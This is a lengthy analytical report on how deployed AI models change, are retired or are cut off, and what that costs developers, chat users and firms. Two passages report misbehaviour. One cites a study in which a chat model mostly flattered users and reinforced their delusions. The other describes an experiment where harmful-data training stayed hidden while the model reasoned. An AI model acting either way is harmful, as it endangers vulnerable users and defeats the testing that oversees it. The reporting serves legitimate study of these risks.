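A z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If 12 claims got worse and 2 got better, z is 2.7 and the firm should look for a cause. If 40 got worse and 30 got better, z is only 1.2, although the net loss is still ten claims. A null test in March would have shown how many answers change without any update.

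The prompts must also stay identical, because small changes in wording can matter more than an update. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models about moral dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. With reasoning off, changing "approve" to "oppose" in the question shifted Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent verdict by 0.91, where 1 is the largest possible shift.

### The 2023 studies and their critics

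Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew public attention to changes in deployed models with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and medical exam questions. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2. The prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it mostly answered only yes or no.

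According to Kaplan, the researchers also tested the same version twice and found that its answers differed 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. Variation that small cannot explain a fall of 33 percentage points.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but disputed the popular conclusion that it had got worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they pointed out that the first version of the study had used only prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite", and neither really did the calculation. The coding test had a similar flaw. It checked whether the output ran as it stood, so the newer model lost points for adding explanatory text around its code.

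Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the 84 and 51 per cent figures come from this revised test. The two results are compatible because the tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every composite with a factor below 30, while the revised test drew composites at random, and about 95 per cent of composites in its range have such a factor. The March model could identify many of these easy cases, such as even numbers. GPT-4 therefore lost a useful behaviour, but the test gives little evidence about whether it lost any underlying ability.

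Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that this distinction matters less to a downstream developer. If the insurance firm's software expects only a label and the model starts adding a polite sentence, the software fails, even if the model is as capable as before.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied the problem from the developer's side. They tested five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, on labelling comments as toxic or not, using two datasets and four ways of writing the prompt. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations of model pair, dataset and prompt (58.8 per cent), and by more than five percentage points in 33 of those.

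The headline figure includes jumps across several models, so it overstates what a developer who followed every release would have experienced. Between consecutive releases, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 cases. These were mostly changes between differently named models, and the study covers only one task. In one dataset, only 41 of 1,000 comments were toxic, so labelling every comment harmless would have been 95.9 per cent accurate, better than any of the models. The researchers report similar results on a measure that accounts for this imbalance.

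The other findings matter more for planning. The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. Between two versions of GPT-3.5, accuracy on one dataset fell from 77 to 67 per cent with the simplest prompt but rose from 73 to 77 per cent with a prompt that included examples. When an update improved overall accuracy, it nearly always turned at least one right answer into a wrong one. A firm that tests only average accuracy will miss these changes.

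### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Repeating a full benchmark every day is expensive, so few outsiders do it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to detect changes in a model. Some APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model, return the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token and recorded these probabilities. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of further training.

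They then made hourly checks for more than four months on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected models with public weights, which several hosting companies offer under the same name. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

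OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes over 6.9 endpoint-years of observation. About six would be expected at the average rate, so this is fair evidence that OpenAI kept its versions stable. The study did not cover Anthropic's or Google's own services. Its method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and there was no confirmed list of real changes to check the results against. At least one of the 37 detected changes looked superficial, and two were counted twice because the provider sold the same model under a free and a paid name.

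The largest recent shift occurred under a model name that came with no promise of stability. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. They compared their October 2025 results for "gpt-5-chat-latest" with mid-August results for the same name and prompts. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed.

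The API also offered dated versions that testers could have used, so Kirgis and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the product can change the next day. The change was also an improvement. A rule that froze the August model would have protected developers who relied on how it responded, but left vulnerable users with the worse version.

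In the same study, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface that ordinary people use. Stable test results through one therefore do not guarantee stable behaviour in the other.

Smaller changes in behaviour are common. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' scores daily before the November 2026 midterm elections. Over 25 days, the scores that Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus gave to presidential actions moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. On any one day, the same models differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so scores varied more between suppliers than over the 25 days. Some of the movement over time may come from the order of the questions, which changed daily, and from the election.

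*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) looked at formatting failures that break software. In a small manual trial of several Claude versions, one returned JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed one the next day. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but a single failure could easily be chance, and only a null test could distinguish the two explanations.

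### What a pinned version leaves open

AI companies offer a partial remedy in dated snapshots, which are versions of a model with the release date in the name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A developer who uses this name instead of "gpt-5" pins the version and is unaffected by later updates. This works only if the company keeps the dated name pointing to the same model. In May 2025, Google redirected the dated name of its March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version.

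Even if the company keeps its word, pinning a model fixes its weights but not the hardware, software and settings used to run it. Huang counts both the model's version and the date the company served it as part of what a test measures.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in how the company directed requests to its servers. On 5 August 2025 it began sending 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A user's later messages tended to follow the first, so some people were affected much more than others.

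Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made the software that picks the next word discard the most likely one. None of these faults involved an update to the models, so pinning a version did not protect developers.

Anthropic was slow to find the causes of the decline. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes. It published the full account five days later, 43 days after the first fault began.

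In that account, Anthropic said that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This announced constraint is fairly specific, but customers would find it hard to check, because a routing fault and a deliberate switch to a cheaper model can look the same from outside.

The promise also covers less than customers might assume. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because long delays made the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. After users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

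Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other problems from the same weeks. A change on 26 March was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. A wider set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

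Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April. According to Anthropic's dates, the company had already fixed the first two problems and had not yet caused the third. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to whether a service is faulty on a given day, though Anthropic says they helped it find the causes in both years.

The table shows what a developer could have done about each change.

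| Change | Would pinning the version have helped? | What else would have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI updates "gpt-5-chat-latest", 2025 | Yes, with a dated version | Regular tests |
| Anthropic misroutes Sonnet 4 requests, 2025 | No | A second supplier |
| Anthropic lowers Claude Code's default effort, 2026 | No | Setting the effort by hand |
| Anthropic adds a length instruction to Claude Code, 2026 | No | Calling the API directly |

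The 2026 problems did not affect Anthropic's API, so the insurance firm would not have noticed them if it sent claims directly to the API. If it had built its software on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, it would have had the same problems as Claude Code's users.

A model's settings can also hide a change in its behaviour. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and varied the harmful share. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share rose. A company that tested the model only with reasoning on could therefore approve it, and a developer who later turned reasoning off to save money would be the first to see the problem. The experiment used one small model and deliberately harmful training data,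 so it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial services.

### Notice before retirement

A pinned version stays available only until the company retires it. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice for generally available models, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). In their 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice and Google promised at least two weeks for preview models.

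| Service | Notice given | End date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 and Claude Sonnet 3 (Anthropic) | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic) | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 (OpenAI) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| OpenAI models in Cursor | 28 August 2026 | 12 November 2026, later cancelled | 76 |

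Each time, Anthropic gave more notice than it had promised, and in two cases it gave about three times as much. The extra months helped customers, but a careful firm could not have planned on them.

These notice periods apply to the API. ChatGPT users had no such warning when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the chat interface in August 2025. Customers also get no fixed notice period when a government intervenes, as one did when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5.

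Six months is enough time to change a model's name in a program but may be too little for a product that needs fresh testing. GPT-5's first version will have run for 16 months, from August 2025 to December 2026, so a firm that built a two-year product on it at launch has to switch models two-thirds of the way through. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working on the same day. Some old settings also fail on the replacements, so a program that sends the "minimal" reasoning setting needs rewriting.

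Retiring a model can also change what its users pay. Suppose the insurance firm sends GPT-5 mini two billion tokens a month and receives 200 million back. At the prices TecAdmin lists, this costs $900 a month. The same volume would cost $3,000 on GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends, and $300 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The firm has to run the tests to find out whether Luna sorts claims well enough, and the six months give it time to do so.

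### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a popular tool for writing code, offers its users models from several companies. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in shares. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff on 12 November, and would not supply Cursor with its next model, Astra.

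OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice the contract allowed, which was 76 days.

It is less clear how much Cursor's users stood to lose. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models accounted for roughly 5 per cent of user traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*. Cursor had an interest in making the loss sound small, and an average reveals little about the effect on teams that used only OpenAI's models. Developers could also have kept using the models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, as IDC explained in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Within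 hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, Euronext reported.

The developers had no part in the dispute and no enforceable contract with OpenAI through Cursor. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out a gap in European law. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch suppliers on two months' notice and take their data with them, but the rules do not help customers whose supplier withdraws. Nobody has ruled on whether they cover AI models.

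OpenAI did not carry out the plan. On 12 November it extended access without giving a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement under which Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX uses the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

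The reversal was good for most users, but teams that believed the announcement and spent October moving to another model did unnecessary work, which teams that ignored the deadline avoided. If this happens often, customers will learn to wait until the last day to switch, and notice periods will stop working. For the 20 days between the old deadline and the new deal, nobody outside the talks knew how long access would last.

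### Thirty-five days' notice of new terms

Anthropic published a revised usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November, giving customers 35 days to read it and adjust. This is better than the practice Suzor found at social media platforms, about half of which did not promise to tell users about new terms.

Thirty-five days is less than a fifth of the notice OpenAI gave before retiring GPT-5. Yet a new prohibition can hurt the insurance firm more than a retirement, because the firm cannot switch to the next version. Thirty-five days might be enough to add a warning to a screen, but not to hire and train people to review claims. An AI company could give longer notice for clauses that restrict existing uses and apply the others sooner.

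The policy also lets Anthropic agree to different terms in contracts with governments. There are good reasons for this, since an agency may have legal duties and powers that no private customer has. But the public text therefore describes the rules for most customers only. Citizens whose cases an agency handles with Claude, and firms that compete with government contractors, cannot learn from it which restrictions apply. In Fuller's terms, the exception makes the policy less general, and the private contracts make part of it secret. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing which clauses may differ in government contracts, without revealing the contracts themselves.

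### Harm, and what users gain from change

These studies counted different answers, lower scores or days of notice, but none measured how much the changes harmed people who relied on the services. If accuracy fell from 94 to 92 per cent, the insurance firm might only have to correct a few claims, or it might lose a large customer, depending on what it has promised and how quickly it notices. To estimate the harm, researchers would need downstream developers' records of hours spent on repairs, failures that reached customers, and products abandoned.

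They would also need to know what would have happened without the change. GPT-3.5 got better at identifying prime numbers over the same period that GPT-4 got worse. Chen and colleagues also mention an earlier project, ChatLog, in which most shifts in ChatGPT's benchmark scores were below 5 per cent. Dramatic reversals are more likely to attract attention than months without changes, so the published cases probably make services look less stable than they are. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing what to monitor before they knew the results, and they recorded less than one suspected change per endpoint per year.

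Users benefit considerably from changes to deployed services. People who talk to ChatGPT about their delusions got a safer model within two months without doing anything. Newer models are often more capable, and some, such as GPT-6 Luna, are cheaper. A company that had to give long notice before changing a service would have had to leave the 2025 routing fault in place during the notice period. Ordinary chat users, who have no test suite or software built around a particular version, probably gain from most updates.

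The insurance firm gains less from an update it didn't ask for, because its prompts fit the old model. If the old and new versions run side by side for a while, the firm can test the new one on its own claims, rewrite its prompts and switch when the results are good enough. The supplier pays to keep both running and uses computing power on the old model that could have gone to the new one. Ma and colleagues' results suggest the overlap is worth having even when the new model is better on average, since the best prompt for one version was often not the best for the next.

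## Experiments, surveys and statistics: how people and firms respond

ChatGPT users lost access to the model GPT-4o twice, in August 2025 and again in February 2026, and researchers have since classified tens of thousands of their protests. The evidence on firms is thinner and comes mostly from one survey of managers and studies of other industries.

### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that there was no deprecation period. Once an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it, and old conversations opened in GPT-5.

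Users protested on X against the removal of GPT-4o, under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored it for paying subscribers. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, he promised "plenty of notice" if the company removed it again. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked, so subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it.

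On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models now let users adjust the warmth, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. With several hundred million users, 0.1 per cent is several hundred thousand people.

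The notice was 15 days, about a twelfth of what OpenAI usually gives API customers. Altman had not said how many days would count as "plenty", so people could disagree about whether 15 was enough. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users more time. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it announced in May 2026 that it would retire o3 after 90 days and GPT-4.5 after 30. Subscribers still can't tell in advance how much notice they will get before the model they use is retired.

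### What the protesters asked for

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first wave of protest, using 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published under the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or a source of comfort, 13 per cent described depending on it for work, and 6 per cent did both. One user had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

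Lai then tested whether posts that complained of losing a choice were more likely to talk about rights or about grief. Of the 72 posts that explicitly mentioned a lost choice, 31 per cent used the language of rights and consent, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Grief and attachment appeared in 15 per cent of the first group and 14 per cent of the second. The objection to how OpenAI acted therefore seems to be partly separate from the grief.

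That result has two weaknesses. A program searched the posts for set phrases, and although no phrase counted towards both measures, the list for rights included phrases about choice, so a post about a lost choice was likely to match it almost by definition. Most of the difference also comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced", 16 of which used the language of rights.

Wu followed the movement for eight months, until the end of March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute, to sort the posts according to a written codebook. Of these posts, 27,560 contained a specific request. The table gives the share of those posts that contained each request, and one post could contain up to three.

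| Request | Share of posts with a request |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself or take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour, for example by switching models | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Make the transition fair, with notice, time to migrate and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or release it for independent use | 4% |
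| Compensate users | 1% |

Fewer than 12 per cent asked for notice, because the category also includes complaints that the replacement was not good enough. Most people who wanted a fairer transition were not grieving. Only 7 per cent of their posts mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, compared with 25 per cent of the posts that asked for continued access.

These figures probably understate how many users cared about notice. Somebody who would have accepted the retirement with six months' warning had little reason to post under a hashtag that called for keeping the model. The average account also posted about ten times, so the figures give the most weight to the most committed protesters. Wu has so far tested the reliability of the coding only for users' reasons, on 200 posts with one human coder, and not for the requests in the table.

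*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader sample of 137,154 posts from Reddit's main forum about ChatGPT. People go there to discuss the product in general, so the posts give a fairer picture of ordinary complaints. In the week of GPT-5's launch, 27.2 per cent of posts were complaints, and at least 30.5 per cent of those complaints, or at least 8 per cent of all posts that week, involved emotional engagement with the model. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the population, so the share among all ChatGPT users could be quite different. OpenAI researchers, whom Dai and colleagues cite, found that only 1.9 per cent of messages to ChatGPT concerned companionship or social and emotional issues.

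Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment and about using ChatGPT for mental health support began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Their monitoring method could have detected the increase by October 2024, ten months before OpenAI removed the model. OpenAI could presumably have used its own usage data to learn even sooner which users a withdrawal would hurt.

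*Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that a third of discussions on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI partners, were about model changes or ways to soften their effects. Posts about the changes themselves were much more negative than the rest, and the arrival of GPT-5 marked a lasting shift in the community. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit reactions to releases by several companies and found that they varied widely. It recommends keeping established models available during a transition where possible.

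Many protesters called GPT-5 cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that the models had lost empathy and treats the protest as a grief reaction, not a rational judgment of lost ability. That explanation would not cover users who depended on GPT-4o for work, whose prompts and habits were fitted to it however well its successor performed.

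### Grief at the loss and anger at the lack of notice

The best evidence on grief comes from Replika, an app that offers AI companions. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, because of reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's owner responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later the company let users who had signed up before February return to the old version.

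De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day and positive ones from 24 to 60. To rule out a seasonal pattern, they checked the same weeks of 2022, when the share of negative posts barely changed. A different Replika update in June 2023 had no such effect. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the total. When the researchers read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika and 40 to its complete loss.

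These numbers reflect the feelings of people who post on Reddit, and upset users are more likely to post. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. They asked each participant to imagine an update that either left the companion the same or made it cold and rejecting. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

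| | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return removed about 12 of the 42 points that the coldness had added. It also slightly worried people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference. In a second experiment, even an improvement could increase mourning. Mourning was 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better with language, and 40 when it became able to talk to thousands of users at once and fall in love with hundreds of them.

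The participants were imagining a loss, and they used apps designed for intimacy. Most users of ChatGPT or the insurance firm's software have no such relationship to lose. The results probably apply to the minority who talk to a general chatbot as a friend, because De Freitas and colleagues found that mourning depended on whether the companion still seemed the same, and GPT-4o's admirers complained that theirs no longer did.

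Advance notice does not seem to prevent grief when a model is retired. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, which about 200 people attended in San Francisco in August 2025. Platformer reports that users had two months' warning, while Anthropic's schedule shows six months for Claude Sonnet 3. One mourner suggested that everything they were might be "downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet". A mock funeral is partly a party, so attendance is an imperfect measure of grief.

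The way a relationship with a chatbot ends may still affect how people cope. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities of companion users, found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, and that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to repair it. A notice period would give users time to end the relationship themselves. By the same reasoning, when OpenAI brought GPT-4o back without saying for how long, it may have prolonged the distress of some of the people it relieved.

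The data therefore support grief at the loss most strongly and, less firmly, a separate anger at having no say. The claim that people mainly minded the lack of notice has the least support, and none of these studies varied the notice itself. A company could test this claim the next time it retires a chat model by telling a random tenth of users three months earlier than the rest and comparing complaints, cancellations and requests for help. Until a company does this, the best argument for notice in a chat service is that users who depended on GPT-4o for work, who wrote 13 per cent of the posts, could have used the time to adapt.

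### When a better model makes a worse team

People who work with a model learn where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that an update can make this knowledge out of date. They studied settings in which a person reads an AI system's suggestion and then decides, and found that an update can make the system more accurate but the final decisions less accurate.

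Suppose the insurance firm's claims handlers review the model's suggestions on 1,000 claims a week. They have learned that the old model is unreliable on water damage, so they decide those claims themselves and get 95 per cent right. They accept the model's suggestions on all other claims. The new model is much better on water damage but has become bad at theft claims.

| Correct decisions | Old model | New model | New model trained to avoid new mistakes |
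|---|---|---|---|
| 700 ordinary claims | 686 | 693 | 686 |
| 200 water damage claims | 100 | 190 | 120 |
| 100 theft claims | 98 | 50 | 98 |
| Model alone | 884 | 933 | 904 |
| Model with handlers who redo water damage | 974 | 933 | 974 |
| Model with handlers who redo theft | 881 | 978 | 901 |

The new model is right 49 more times per 1,000 claims, yet the team makes 41 more mistakes, because the handlers trust it on theft claims and waste their effort on water damage claims. Once they notice and switch, the team gets 978 right, four more than before. If that takes three weeks at 1,000 claims a week, the firm makes 123 extra mistakes and then needs more than seven months to make up for them. If the supplier updates the model twice a year, the firm could be permanently worse off even though the model keeps improving.

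Bansal and colleagues proposed training the new model with an extra penalty for mistakes that the old one did not make. In the last column of the table, the model trained this way improves less, but the handlers' habits still work. On data from three high-stakes fields, they found that ordinary training methods do not produce such compatible updates. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found in tests of OpenAI's models that even updates that raised overall accuracy nearly always turned some right answers into wrong ones.

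A supplier with millions of customers cannot protect everyone's habits, because each customer has learned different weak spots in the system. For each user, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted the trade-off between the system's accuracy and its compatibility with what that user had learned. The tailored versions improved this trade-off by 12.7 per cent on average in one test, where the "users" were categories of people in a data set, such as husbands and unmarried people. The gains varied widely between users (a standard deviation of 17 points), and some were small.

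An easier remedy is to show people what has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had participants correct a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small grid. After each of five rounds, the researchers replaced the agent with a better or worse version. One group read only that the agent had changed. The other groups watched the two versions play side by side on the same board as before, a random board, or the board where the versions' scores differed most. The last group was significantly better at telling whether an update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse.

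Results from a children's game are weak evidence about insurance, and participants may have judged updates leniently because their own corrections had caused them. But the bias that Solomon and colleagues were trying to correct also appeared in earlier experiments they cite, in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it less accurate. A notice saying "we have updated the model" would do little for such users. The insurance firm could help its handlers more by running both versions on old claims during the notice period and showing them only the claims that the two sort differently, which in this example would direct them to theft claims.

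Ordinary chat users also have to relearn when they change models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined logs from a public chat service that offered GPT-3.5 and added GPT-4 six months later. In their last sessions with GPT-3.5, users phrased their requests in nearly the same way each time. When they tried GPT-4, their phrasing started to vary about as much as a beginner's. These users had chosen to switch and could go back. Somebody whose old model vanished overnight would have to do the same relearning, but couldn't choose when. Since chat users ask about many things, they probably know a model's weak spots less precisely than a claims handler does, and so have less of that knowledge to lose.

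### What managers do when they read about AI rules

Firms face changing rules from both their suppliers and governments, and the best experiment concerns government rules. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States. They showed randomly chosen groups different existing or proposed rules on AI, then asked about plans for adopting AI, budgets and hiring. According to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the material included a general bill on algorithmic accountability, California's privacy law and the approaches of agencies such as the FDA. Because the groups were random, any difference between their answers should come from what they read.

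Managers who had read about regulation generally planned to adopt less AI. Reading about rules for one industry or from one agency reduced their plans less than reading about general rules did. The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), also covers managers' views on ethics. According to Larsen's summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, managers gave more weight to safety, privacy, bias and transparency after reading about regulation, but were less interested in adopting AI.

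This result could mean that firms dislike rules or that they dislike uncertainty, and the experiment can't separate the two. Managers in the comparison group read nothing about regulation, while the others learned both that rules might be costly and that nobody yet knew what they would be. Industry rules may have had a milder effect because specific rules worry managers less or, more simply, because fewer managers thought such rules would apply to them. A better test of stability would show every manager the same rule and vary only how fixed it was, for example by telling half of them that it would stay unchanged for five years.

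The survey also measured intentions in a single sitting in 2019, when few managers had an AI system as general as ChatGPT to adopt. The direction of the result may well still hold, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how many firms a new AI law would deter from adopting AI today.

### The deadline that moved

The EU has since provided a natural test case by postponing part of its AI Act. The Act imposes extra duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, which include software for ranking job applicants. Firms had planned for these duties to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An amendment that took effect in late July 2026, days before the first deadline, moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement penalised firms that had prepared by giving the others more time.

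Suppose a maker of recruitment software spent €400,000 to be ready by August 2026 and pays €8,000 a month to keep its documentation and tests up to date. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, spending the €400,000 sixteen months early costs about €54,000, and sixteen months of upkeep costs €128,000. The firm has lost €182,000 by believing the announced date, while a competitor that ignored the deadline has lost nothing. The early firm can reduce its loss if customers will pay more for a compliant product or if it suspends the upkeep.

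The more lasting effect is on the next deadline. Let q be the chance, as a firm sees it, that the EU will postpone again, and suppose that missing a deadline that holds costs €500,000. The firm does better to prepare on time if:

(1 − q) × 500,000 > q × 182,000

This is true as long as q is below 73 per cent, so one postponement need not stop firms from preparing. If weak enforcement means that missing the deadline costs only €100,000, the limit falls to 35 per cent, and a firm that has just seen one postponement may well expect another. The EU then has Kydland and Prescott's flood plain problem. As more firms wait, the deadline becomes more disruptive, and the EU has a stronger reason to move it again.

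The case for postponing was stronger than this suggests, because the technical standards meant to spell out the duties were late and even a willing firm had to guess what would count as compliance. Keeping the original date would have punished firms for failing to meet unfinished requirements, which breaks Fuller's rule that people must be able to obey the law. The duties could instead have started a fixed time, say a year, after the standards appeared. Firms would not have known the calendar date in advance, but none would have lost money by relying on the schedule.

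AI companies can put their customers in the same position, as OpenAI did when it cancelled its shutoff of Cursor. A company can also change its deadline faster and with less explanation, because it doesn't need a legislature to approve the change.

### Evidence from medical devices and investment

Economists have better data on industries with a longer history of regulation. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) compared the first high-risk medical device of each kind, such as a new kind of heart implant, with later ones. The first spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in FDA approval, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reported Stern's estimate that the delay costs $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market.

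Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technically novel a device was, but were shorter where the FDA had published objective guidelines. This suggests that much of the delay comes from the regulator and the firm having to work out together what evidence is needed, rather than from the difficulty of judging new technology. The first firm to seek approval does that work for the firms that follow. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that small firms, which can least afford this work, are less likely to go first. Stern suggests that earlier guidance would help.

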